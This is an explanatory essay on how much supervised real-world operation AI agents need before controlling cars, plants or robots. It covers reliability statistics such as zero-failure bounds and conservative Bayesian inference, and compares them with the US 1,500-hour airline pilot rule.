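# How much supervised real-world operation an AI agent needs before it controls physical systems

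## What a probation period is for

People who take up dangerous work usually start under supervision. A student pilot flies with an instructor, a new operator at a chemical plant works beside an experienced one, and each must meet some standard before working alone. Companies and regulators now ask much the same of AI agents that control cars, aircraft, industrial plants and robots. Many of these agents run on a learned policy, a controller whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error, whereas older controllers follow rules written by an engineer. Most established ways of assuring a safety-critical system can't be used with machine learning, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), so assurance has to rely more on evidence from real operation.

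At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators spent six months checking a learned controller's suggestions for a distillation column and typing in the ones they accepted, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the controller's supplier, Yokogawa. Yokogawa (2023) announced formal adoption after the controller had run the column for almost a year. These figures don't show whether six months of checking was too long or too short, because that depends on what the plant needed the time for.

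### Terms

Different industries have their own names for the same few ideas. The terms used here are these:

- *Probation* is a period of real operation under supervision or restriction, before an agent may act on its own. Simulation can come first, but it is not probation.
- The *operating envelope* is the set of conditions in which an agent may operate, such as places, speeds, weather, hours or ranges of control settings. For vehicles the legal term is "operational design domain", and the definition in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state motor vehicle department's testing rules, covers environment, time of day and features of the road and traffic. Chemical plants have an equivalent. The US rule on hazardous processes, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, makes employers record safe upper and lower limits for such things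 as temperature, pressure and flow, and evaluate the consequences of leaving them.
- A *promotion criterion* is the test an agent must pass before anyone reduces its supervision or widens its envelope. It can be a count, a judgement or a mixture: California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* combines a minimum number of test miles with a written argument for safety.
- *Demotion* is the return of supervision or restrictions after a failure or new evidence. Under the rules that California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced, the department can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions.
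- *Exposure* is the amount of operation in which a failure could have happened, counted in miles, hours, flights or trials. The words "could have" matter. A month in which the reactor stands idle adds nothing to exposure, and a year of driving in dry weather adds no exposure to ice.

Recent proposals for managing AI agents in office and software work mostly recommend promoting agents to greater autonomy slowly and demoting them quickly. *HAIF* (2026), a scheme for teams that mix people and AI, recommends three, then five, then eight work cycles without a critical error before successive promotions, but lets any team member demote the agent immediately, without formal approval. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. A person must authorize each promotion, while a drop in quality triggers demotion automatically. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous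 Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds a cooling-off condition so that an agent near the threshold does not move repeatedly between levels.

The asymmetry seems right, because another month of supervising a safe agent costs wages, while releasing a dangerous one can do much more damage. The recommended lengths are harder to defend, at least as evidence about rare events, because eight cycles without a critical error are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of nearly one cycle in three.

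### Finding faults, measuring failure, teaching people

A probation period can be used to find faults for engineers to fix, to estimate how often the finished system fails, or to teach operators and their organisation how to run it. These purposes are easy to confuse because the same hours of operation contribute to all three, but they require different conditions and often very different amounts of time.

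Software engineers have long separated testing to find faults from testing to measure a failure rate. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls these debug testing and operational testing. In debug testing, the tester picks the inputs most likely to break the program, so engineers testing the reactor controller would change the feed abruptly or make a sensor stick. In operational testing, the tester gives the program the same mix of inputs it will meet in use and waits for failures, so the engineers would leave the controller to run ordinary production.

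Debug testing may well find more faults per hour, but the number of failures it produces says little about the number to expect in service, because the tester chose the conditions. Frankl and colleagues conclude that it leaves no "technically defensible assessment" of the resulting reliability. Finding more faults also does not guarantee a better system, since a method that finds many trivial faults can leave a program less reliable than one that finds a few serious ones. In their models, which kind of testing produces the more reliable program depends on how the faults are distributed.

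Finding an agent's faults can take far less time than showing that dangerous upsets are rare enough. Suppose the reactor controller begins probation with three faults, one that upsets the reactor about once a day, one about once a week and one about once a month. After six months the engineers have seen and fixed all three, and the last two months have passed without an upset. The trial has been long enough to find those faults. But suppose the owner will accept a dangerous upset no more than once in a hundred years of running. At 95% confidence, two months without an upset are still compatible with one every three weeks, and it would take about three centuries of running without an upset to support the owner's figure on that evidence alone (the next section gives the arithmetic). A fourth fault that causes an upset once in ten years would have had only about a one in twenty chance of appearing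 during the six months.

The example counts only the last two months because every repair changes the controller, and hours from before the last repair describe an earlier version. Finding and fixing bugs therefore keeps resetting the record needed for measurement. More testing does not fully remove this difficulty. Bertolino and Strigini note in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that only exhaustive testing can prove that a program has no faults.

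Supervision also distorts the measurement. An operator who takes over at the first sign of trouble may prevent a failure that the trial is meant to count, so someone has to judge what would have happened without the intervention. A record with no failures reflects the performance of the controller and the operator together, and is weaker evidence of how the controller would perform unsupervised.

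Probation also has to last long enough for operators to learn what normal behaviour looks like in a controller that may move valves in ways no person would, when to step in, and how to run the process if the controller stops. The US process safety rule already requires employers to train affected workers in a change before the changed process starts up. At Yokkaichi, the plant's production technology manager said the six months of review had reduced the risk and "helped operators understand and trust the model", a reason based on safety and people rather than a failure rate. Even after the review, operators rang a colleague during the first 35 days of autonomous running to ask whether they could stop the AI, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*.

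How long probation takes depends on the operators. Every shift may need to see a start-up, a change of feed and a shutdown, and if the plant shuts down once a year, that could mean waiting a year. Operators' trust is a poor guide to whether the controller is safe, because they tend to relax after a run of quiet weeks, however soon the next failure is. Operators also get no practice at taking over during quiet weeks, so the plant probably has to stage failures to prepare them for rare ones.

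### How a trained agent differs from a human novice

Society has much experience deciding when a person may work alone, but much of that experience depends on facts about people that are not true of a trained agent.

Newly licensed drivers each have their own weaknesses, but cars running the same software largely share theirs. *Certified Control* (2021) mentions Tesla owners who posted demonstrations of their own cars repeating mistakes that had led to fatal accidents. Social media posts about old software are weak evidence of how common such mistakes were, but they illustrate how the same fault can appear in many cars. Shared faults help during probation, because an hour of operation by any copy is evidence about every other copy. After promotion they are dangerous, because a fault that appears only in heavy snow can affect the whole fleet on the day of the first heavy snowfall.

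Fleets also gather experience faster than any person can. By 2020 the self-driving company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles, which would take a person driving 10,000 miles a year two thousand years. This makes calendar time a bad unit for an agent's probation: a thousand vehicles collect as many vehicle-hours in a month as one vehicle would in more than eighty years. But if all thousand vehicles spend the month in one city under the same weather, those hours are less varied than one would expect from their number. A controller built for a single reactor has no fleet, so it gains only one hour of experience per hour of operation.

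An update may change the behaviour of every copy of an agent overnight, whereas a person's skill rarely changes much that quickly. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) treats the relevance of past operation as uncertain once either the system or its conditions change. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, would demote an agent automatically for reasons such as a model upgrade that worsens results.

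The last difference is perhaps the hardest to allow for. An examiner who watches a learner drive for half an hour can infer a lot that the test didn't cover, because the examiner knows roughly how human abilities go together. Someone who can park neatly can almost certainly also recognise a child on a tricycle. We have no such background knowledge about a learned policy. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) explains that even for ordinary software, a reliability result is specific to one operational profile, the mix of situations in which the system ran.

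Experiments on language-model agents show that their competence can be uneven. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the agents' tools fail. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. From the oldest models to the newest, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. None of these agents controlled a machine, so the scores do not transfer to a reactor or a car. Still, few people would expect a clerk who can cancel a booking to fail because the customer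 phrased the request differently, and short tests of humans rely on expectations like that.

### How bad a failure is, and whether anyone can undo it

How much supervised operation a reactor controller needs depends on the worst failure it can cause. If the worst it can do is spoil a batch, the operator can switch back to conventional control, and the plant can discard the product and learn from the fault. Probation can then be fairly short, because faults found after promotion will each ruin only a batch. But if the controller can set off a runaway reaction, in which heat builds up faster than the cooling system removes it, the plant cannot acceptably wait for that failure to happen in order to discover it.

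*Trusting an Agent Beyond Your Expertise* (Eisele, 2026) draws the same distinction from a much smaller job, an AI agent's repair of a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. It says that how much authority to delegate depends partly on how far the effects of a mistake could spread and what options there are for recovery. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. They would also raise the requirements as human review decreases, since an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working without review.

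The worst failures are usually the rarest, so a probation period of practical length reveals the least about them. Rabanser and colleagues give the US aviation regulator's target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which no trial period could demonstrate by itself. Beyond some point, extending the trial adds very little evidence. Designers can instead narrow the operating envelope or add a safety layer, a separate, simpler mechanism that blocks or overrides the agent's commands when they would take the system outside that envelope. At Yokkaichi, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active and operators could stop the AI at any time. Those safeguards make six months of review easier to defend.

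Another option is to raise the stakes as the record of safe operation grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes an approach called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys vehicles in stages, limiting the risk early on while safe operation provides evidence for the next stage. The reactor's operator could likewise stop supervising different tasks at different times. The operator might leave the controller alone during steady production after a few months, provided the interlocks work, but supervise every start-up for years.

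## How much failure-free operation proves how much safety

The limits quoted for the reactor controller came from a short formula that calculates an upper limit on the failure rate from the amount of failure-free operation. Its best-known use is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND. In it, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

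### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r per mile, independently of what happened in earlier miles. The chance of getting through one mile without a failure is 1 − r, and the chance for n miles is (1 − r)^n. When r is small, this is almost exactly exp(−rn), where rn is the expected number of failures in n miles.

If the expected number of failures is three, the chance of seeing none is exp(−3), or about 5%. So any failure rate above 3/n per mile would have less than a 5% chance of producing n failure-free miles. This makes 3/n the 95% confidence bound, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at that confidence level after n miles without a failure. Supporting a claimed rate of r therefore takes about 3/r failure-free miles.

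For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this comes to 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Commercial fleets are now much larger, and 3,000 cars driven the same way would need five months. Completing California's minimum of 50,000 test miles without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one per 17,000 miles.

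"95% confidence" here means that cars worse than the benchmark would have failed the test at least 95% of the time, not that there is a 95% probability that the cars are safe. Many good cars would fail it too. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, and even a fleet ten times safer would have about a one in four chance of at least one death.

A clean record also gives only an upper limit on the death rate. Estimating the rate requires counting deaths. The standard deviation of a count of x deaths is about the square root of x, so the 95% margin of error, as a share of the count, is about 1.96 divided by that square root. Getting the margin down to 20% takes 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, a test needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the fleet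 is only 5% safer, the test needs 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock point out that even these figures are optimistic, because they rest on the assumption that the human death rate is known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

A failure during the test raises the upper bound on the failure rate, but the record is still useful evidence. The bound is still the highest rate that would have a 5% chance of producing that many failures or fewer.

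| Deaths during the test | Bound, as a number of expected deaths | Miles needed to support 1.09 deaths per 100 million | Bound after 275 million miles, in deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | 1.09 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | 1.73 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | 2.29 |

The table's figures hold only if the company fixes the length of the test in advance. If it plans for 275 million miles and extends the test to 435 million only because somebody died, a fleet no better than human drivers gets two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to nearly 8%.

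### A hundred controllers for four months

The same arithmetic applies to a plant. If the owner will accept one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, the controller needs about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. That would take a single unit 34 years, or a hundred identical units 3,000 hours each, which is about four months.

The four-month version assumes that all the units run the same software with the same settings, and that somebody notices and records every dangerous failure. It also assumes that the operating hours include the conditions of later service in roughly the right proportions. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) makes that last assumption explicitly for vehicle tests and warns that favouring some scenarios can lead to wrong conclusions. If every plant shuts down each December, 300,000 hours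 collected between May and August include none of those shutdowns.

The units must also fail independently. Suppose a fault appears only when the price of electricity goes negative, and all hundred plants buy from the same market. Then running a hundred units through one afternoon of negative prices provides little more evidence than running one.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, showed how much a small doubt about independence can matter. Their example uses a target from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, that a protection system should fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. They assumed that the assessor had a 5% suspicion that successes and failures cluster, and calculated the lowest confidence in meeting the target that was compatible with that suspicion.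 As failure-free tests accumulated, this confidence rose at first, then fell towards zero.

The decline makes sense in the extreme case, where every test repeats the result of the one before. A system that fails on one demand in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of a perfect record, whether the engineers run ten tests or ten million. A very long run of successes therefore begins to suggest that the tests were all alike. This is a worst case, and few assessors would hold exactly those beliefs. Still, it suggests that once a record is long, the plant's owner gains more by showing that conditions varied than by adding another month under the same conditions.

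### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

For the most dangerous systems, the formula requires an impossible amount of failure-free operation. Demonstrating the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion failure-free hours. Such a strict target is reasonable because it still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

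Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same result by a different argument. For someone who starts with no knowledge of a system, a failure-free period gives only an even chance that the system will run for as long again. That person would have to observe a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA study, Butler and Finelli consider a stricter requirement, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, a system that just met this requirement would take an average of 114 years to produce its first failure.

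Engineers can fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement, but reaching a very low failure rate this way can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this with records from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell as researchers removed its bugs. On the fitted trend, the program would meet the requirement once 23 bugs were removed, but the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Frequent faults appear before rare ones, so each successive repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

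Redundancy helps software less than it helps hardware. Several teams can write separate versions of a program and combine the outputs by majority vote, but experiments found that the versions fail together more often than chance would predict, partly because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others. A developer's track record is also weak evidence. If ten out of ten earlier projects met their targets and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the eleventh a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target, which is far higher than one in a billion.

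Butler and Finelli find an exception for a system that has to act only once a day and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second. In theory, 1.3 years of testing could show that such a system meets the aviation-like figure. An emergency shutdown system is closer to this case than a flight controller, which handles ten or more inputs every second. But engineers would have to generate realistic emergencies and check each response, and checking often takes longer than the response.

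These results are more than thirty years old, but they rest on arithmetic, not on the technology of the time. Fleets have grown since then. A million cars each driving for an hour a day would collect three billion hours in a little over eight years. But that evidence would come after promotion, and it would count only if nobody changed the software in the meantime.

Neither paper denies that very reliable systems exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that were reportedly down for less than three minutes a year, but that figure came from long use. They advise designing the surrounding system so that safety doesn't depend on showing that the software is that reliable. British nuclear guidelines took this approach. They barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software failed on fewer than one demand in 10,000, so a plant that needed greater reliability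 had to add a separate protection system.

### Is counting deaths the right test?

An essay on the blog Driverless Future calls the RAND argument "full of flaws". It is clearly right that the deaths Kalra and Paddock count are not independent events, since a single crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes in 2015 instead gives 291 million miles, so this correction changes little.

The essay's main objection is that deaths are not the only evidence of how safe a car is. A car that is bad at avoiding fatal crashes will probably be bad at avoiding minor ones too, and minor crashes are common enough to measure. On Kalra and Paddock's own figures, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would support the claim that a car's injury rate is no higher than the human rate, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would support the same claim about crashes. It is unrealistic to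 expect no injuries or crashes in traffic, but a fleet could also drive the miles needed to estimate the two rates within 20%, which are 125 million for injuries and 51 million for crashes.

The strength of the argument depends on the link between minor crashes and deaths. Decades of records describe this link for human drivers, but a learned policy's abilities may not be correlated in the same way. According to the essay, it is hard to imagine a car with few minor crashes and many deaths. That is a reasonable starting guess, but it doesn't replace measuring the link.

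Miles also differ in difficulty. Interstate highways carried about a quarter of American traffic in 2015 but had only about 12% of the fatal accidents. A company that collected all its miles there should therefore compare its cars with a fatal accident rate about half the national average, and would need about twice as many miles.

The essay also argues that a fleet's failure rate falls over time, because engineers can correct a fault in every car after one crash, and that a company can ground the whole fleet at once. Grounding limits the harm a bad fleet can do, but it doesn't make the earlier record more informative. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make a system worse by any amount, so counting miles driven before an update requires a separate argument, which a later section covers.

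### Giving credit for what engineers already know

Perhaps the strongest objection to the zero-failure bound is that it leaves out everything engineers knew before the test. Two controllers with the same clean record get the same bound, even if one has a thoroughly verified safety layer and the other has none. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. The assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then uses the record to update those probabilities. But hardly anyone can defend a probability for every possible failure rate, and when the record contains few failures or none, the result depends heavily on the initial probabilities.

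Conservative Bayesian Inference, the method used in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, needs much less. In the paper's main example, engineers aim for cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and before road testing the assessor is 90% confident that they have succeeded. The assessor also sets a floor, the lowest failure rate a real car could achieve, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. The method then uses the set of beliefs that fits both statements and gives the least confidence in the final claim.

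With a clean record, the worst case puts the 90% on cars that only just meet the goal and the remaining 10% on cars only just worse than human drivers, since those are the unsafe cars most likely to have a clean record. The odds that the cars meet the goal start at 9 to 1. Driving n miles without a death multiplies those odds by exp((p − g)n), where p is the human death rate per mile and g is the engineers' goal for that rate. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the odds have to grow by a factor of about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure.

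If an assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the odds have to grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million failure-free miles, well above the figure Kalra and Paddock calculated at RAND. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 273 million, almost exactly their figure. For the plant controller, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that it fails no more than once in ten million hours needs about 75,000 failure-free hours instead of 300,000, which a hundred units would accumulate in roughly a month.

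So the saving depends on the starting belief, which itself needs evidence. The study suggests using simulation without failures, how similar systems performed after passing similar checks, and verification of a simple safety layer that uses no machine learning. For a learned policy with no such layer, it is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement.

For some claims, the method needs no fewer miles than the ordinary bound. It can't support a claim that the failure rate is below the engineers' goal, however long the car drives without failure, because the assessor's beliefs don't specify how likely different rates below the goal are. When the claimed rate is just above the goal, good and bad cars have such similar failure rates that a clean record barely distinguishes them. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal, the method needs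 more miles than the ordinary bound for any claimed rate less than about a third above the goal.

A single death makes an even bigger difference. The study's formula then requires a total of about 1.6 billion miles to support the human rate, compared with 435 million under the ordinary bound. This is because the floor in the example is so low, at one death per million billion miles. The assessor hasn't ruled out that the good cars almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that these are not the good cars. A company that relies on this method to shorten its probation should expect a much longer one if a death occurs.

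### Records with missing details

All of these calculations take the record as given. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026) examines what happens when a log shows that a failure occurred but not what kind it was. Its example is a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows a planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger.

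If there are no failures, the assessor needs the same number of correct decisions whether or not the log records failure types. After one failure, the numbers can differ greatly. In one case, the monitor failed after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knew the type of failure, and could put a lower bound on the rate of each type, needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as an assessor with the less detailed log appeared to need. If the assessor could put a lower bound only on the total failure rate, no finite number was enough.

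A less detailed log can make the monitor look better, again because of the worst case. An assessor who cannot rule out that a good monitor almost never misses a danger must treat one missed danger as strong evidence against the monitor. If the log records only "failure", the calculation groups missed dangers with false alarms, which a good monitor might well produce, so the failure no longer counts as strong evidence against it. The study recommends calculating the result for every combination of failure types that the log allows and using the lowest.

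The decision counts are based on illustrative targets and can't be converted into miles or crashes. The study also assumes that the log contains every failure and that reviewers judged each one correctly, which is a strong assumption when the monitor has intervened. Counting errors affect even the simple bound. If a fleet reports no deaths in 275 million miles but one went unrecorded, the correct bound is 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, and the record does not show that the fleet matches human drivers.

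## Airline pilots and the 1,500-hour rule

The United States generally requires 1,500 hours of flying to become an airline first officer, the pilot who sits beside the captain. This rule sets a minimum amount of experience, as do the supervised hours that many places require of young drivers and the minimum test miles that California requires for driverless cars. Pilots must also pass tests at almost every stage of their careers, so their licensing can be used to compare experience requirements with tests.

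### From the Colgan Air crash to the rule

On the night of 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, when its airspeed fell without either pilot noticing. A device called a stick shaker then warned them that the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The captain should have pushed the control column forward but repeatedly pulled it back, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into a house. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

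Neither pilot was a beginner. The captain had flown 3,379 hours and the first officer 2,244, according to Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues in *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*. But the captain had only 111 hours on that type of aircraft and had repeatedly failed flying tests with an examiner. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that he had concealed some of these failures from Colgan, and that the airline had largely overlooked his poor results in its own training. Both pilots were also short of sleep.

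Total flight hours became an issue partly because the pilots had discussed them. Five minutes before the crash, the first officer mentioned having seen very little ice in 1,600 hours of flying before joining Colgan. The captain replied that the airline had hired him with about 625 hours. Victims' families could read this exchange in a public transcript, and The Air Current suggests it may explain why the crash led to the 1,500-hour rule even though both pilots were fairly experienced. None of the accident investigators' 25 new recommendations concerned total flight hours.

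Members of Congress pointed to the first officer's flight hours when hired, which were below 1,500 according to *A Measure of Time* (Werfelman, 2012). The official totals imply about 1,470 hours, not the 1,600 mentioned in the cockpit. A 1,500-hour minimum would have delayed both pilots' arrival at Colgan, but it would not have barred either from the flight that crashed, since both had passed 1,500 hours by then. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, estimated that its whole package of new pilot rules would have made the crash about 35% less likely.

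Congress passed the law in August 2010, and the hours requirement took effect three years later. Before that, a first officer needed only a commercial pilot certificate, which takes about 250 hours. First officers now need an airline transport pilot certificate, as captains already did, and the standard version requires 1,500 hours and a minimum age of 23. The law let the FAA accept fewer hours from people with suitable academic training, so it created a restricted certificate, open to pilots from the age of 21, with these minimums:

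- 750 hours for pilots trained by the military
- 1,000 hours for graduates of approved bachelor's degrees in aviation
- 1,250 hours for graduates of approved two-year associate's degrees in aviation

In *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013), the FAA estimated that requiring first officers to hold an airline transport pilot certificate would cost $6.4 billion, before savings of $2.3 billion from the reduced minimums. The FAA had to enforce this requirement, but it listed the benefits as "No Identifiable Accident Benefits". By contrast, it expected the training course and aircraft-specific qualification that it added to the rule to cost $313 million and bring safety benefits worth $577 million. An earlier FAA analysis did find some possible benefit from flight hours, identifying four airline accidents in a decade, with two deaths in total, that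 the extra experience might have made about 55% less likely.

### Why accident records cannot settle the matter

Boss and colleagues looked for an effect of flight hours in 50 major US airline accidents between 1991 and 2010, nearly all of those that led to a full investigation report. In 48 of them, the first officer had at least 2,000 hours. In the other two, the first officers had 1,096 and 1,420 hours. Investigators cited pilot performance as a cause or contributing factor in 34 of the 50 accidents, but in neither of those two. Boss and colleagues conclude that their findings do not support the idea that a 1,500-hour minimum will make airlines safer.

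Two accidents are too few to support much of a conclusion either way. If someone drew two of the 50 at random, there would be about a one in ten chance that neither involved pilot performance.

A larger problem is that the study includes only flights that ended in an accident. First officers with fewer than 1,500 hours were on board in 4% of these accidents. If they also flew on 4% of all flights, their accident rate was average. If they flew on 1%, it was four times the average, and if they flew on 10%, it was less than half. Boss and colleagues did not know what share of all flights these pilots flew on, but they think it highly likely that airlines employed very few of them at the time.

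The same gap affects a result that seems to favour the rule. First officers with only a commercial certificate were involved in 3 of the 31 accidents up to 2000, but in 9 of the 19 after that. These pilots may have been more dangerous, or airlines may have hired more of them. Several airlines did lower their minimum hours in 2006 and 2007 because they could not find enough pilots.

Even complete employment records might not have been enough. US airlines made more than 139 million departures in those two decades, with about one major accident per 2.8 million departures. Under the zero-failure bound, low-hour first officers would have needed about eight million flights without a major accident to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate was no worse than average.

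Total hours may also be the wrong measure of experience. The Colgan captain's 111 hours on the aircraft type were the fewest of any captain in the 50 accidents. This is weak evidence, because the study has no figures for captains who were equally new to their aircraft and flew safely.

### Hours and training results

Because accidents are rare, researchers have mostly studied training instead. In the Pilot Source Studies, they track newly hired first officers through training at regional airlines, which fly smaller aircraft, often on behalf of the major carriers, and count how many need extra sessions and how many fail to finish. *Pilot Source Study* (Smith, NewMyer and colleagues, 2010) was the first. *Pilot Source Study 2015* (Smith, Bjerke and colleagues, 2016) and *Pilot Source Study 2018* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2020) continued the series after the rule took effect.

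| Study | Pilots | Hired | Initial training results by total flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2,156 at six airlines | 2005–2009 | Pilots with 500 to 1,000 hours had the best results |
| 2012 | 4,024 at seven other airlines | 2005–2011 | Pilots with 1,001 to 1,500 hours did well, but those with 501 to 1,000 needed more extra training |
| 2015 | 6,734 at 19 airlines | 2013–2015 | About 7% of pilots with 1,500 hours or fewer failed to finish, against about 25% of those with more than 4,500 |
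| 2018 | 9,776 at five airlines | 2015–2018 | 95.7% finished with 750 to 999 hours and 94.0% with 1,000 to 1,500, against 89% overall |

Pilots with more than 1,500 hours did not do best in initial training in any of the four studies. This is probably due to factors other than flight time. Pilots with many hours tend to be older and further from their last classroom. In the 2018 study, 95% of pilots who had graduated within the previous five years finished training, compared with half of those who had graduated more than 35 years earlier. Since 2013, pilots hired with fewer than 1,500 hours have also had to come from the military or an approved degree program, so comparing pilots by hours partly compares their schooling. The later studies have no data on pilots with 300 hours, because airlines could no longer hire them.

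More experienced pilots did somewhat better on real airline flights. New first officers start by flying passengers under the supervision of a specially qualified captain. In the 2015 study, those who needed unusually long supervision averaged slightly fewer total hours than the others (2,696 against 2,914). The gap was wider for hours in multi-engine aircraft (1,079 against 1,584). The pilots who needed longer supervision had also spent more time teaching others to fly (1,104 hours against 917). Smith and colleagues report that all these effects were small, but the differences suggest that experience helps more when it resembles the job.

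The 1,500-hour rule sets few requirements for the type of flying a pilot must do. It requires some flying at night, on instruments and cross-country, but only 50 of the hours must be in a multi-engine aircraft. Many pilots build up the rest as flight instructors, often in small single-engine aircraft. After the rule took effect, regional airlines' recruits had more total hours than before but fewer multi-engine hours.

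*The Impact of the First Officer Qualification Ruling* (Shane, 2015) gives more reason to doubt that extra hours produced better recruits. It compared 232 pilots hired by one regional airline before the rule with 184 hired soon after it. Average experience rose from 1,654 to 3,095 hours, yet the later recruits were more likely to need extra training and less likely to finish training. Shane did not measure education or military background, so these results may reflect a change in who applied, either because of the rule or for some unrelated reason.

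All these studies measure training results, not accidents, and nobody has shown how closely the two are connected. The Colgan captain, for example, had finished airline training. The recorded flight hours are also self-reported. The sponsors of the 2018 study included the Regional Airline Association, which opposes the rule, and a body that accredits aviation degree programs, whose graduates did well in the study.

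Researchers in Australia watched pilots at work instead. Observers sat in the cockpit on 287 ordinary short-haul flights, Werfelman reports, and recorded, for example, whether the aircraft had the right speed and rate of descent at 1,000 and 500 feet before landing. First officers with 1,500 hours or fewer flew as accurately as those with more. They left the autopilot on for longer, switching it off at an average of 655 feet, compared with 1,168 feet for the more experienced group. Observers gave crews lower marks for checking each other's work when these first officers flew with experienced captains, but the difference was small and may have been due to chance.

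However, the flights were all normal, and crews may have left the harder ones to the more experienced pilot. A pilot with few hours might handle an ordinary approach well but a stall badly. The Australian researchers suggest simulator studies of abnormal conditions to check for such a difference.

### The union's case and the airlines' case

The Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union, strongly supports the rule. In *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety*, written for the union, Perkinson (2026) says that nearly 1,100 people died in US airline accidents in the two decades before the 2010 law, and that the fatality rate then fell by 99.8% up to 2024. The hours requirement can't explain all of that fall, because the same law also brought new limits on working hours, better records of pilots' training and systems for managing safety risks. In about a third of the accidents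 that Boss and colleagues studied, investigators did not cite pilot performance.

The fall in deaths is also weak evidence for the union's argument, because it began before the requirement took effect. In a 2022 submission to the FAA, the union counted only one passenger death since 2010 in an airline accident to which pilot performance had contributed, and that was in 2019. By that count, there were none between the passage of the law and August 2013, even though airlines could still hire first officers with 250 hours throughout that period. However, three years is a short period for such rare events.

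Regional airlines argue that good training matters more than accumulated hours. In 2022 Republic Airways asked the FAA to let graduates of its own academy start at 750 hours, as military pilots can. Werfelman's *Bending the 1,500-Hour Rule?* reports that Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, supported the request and compared structured training with hundreds of hours in a single-engine aircraft "without curriculum, mentoring or monitoring". A Teamsters local representing pilots at five regional airlines replied that there is no substitute for experience. The FAA rejected the request.

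American Action Forum's *Flight Hours Rule Fails to Address Safety* examines the three fatal regional crashes of the preceding decade that raised questions about the pilots' skill. In all three, both pilots had well over 1,500 hours. This is good evidence that 1,500 hours of flying doesn't prevent pilots' mistakes, but it doesn't show that pilots with 300 hours would make no more of them.

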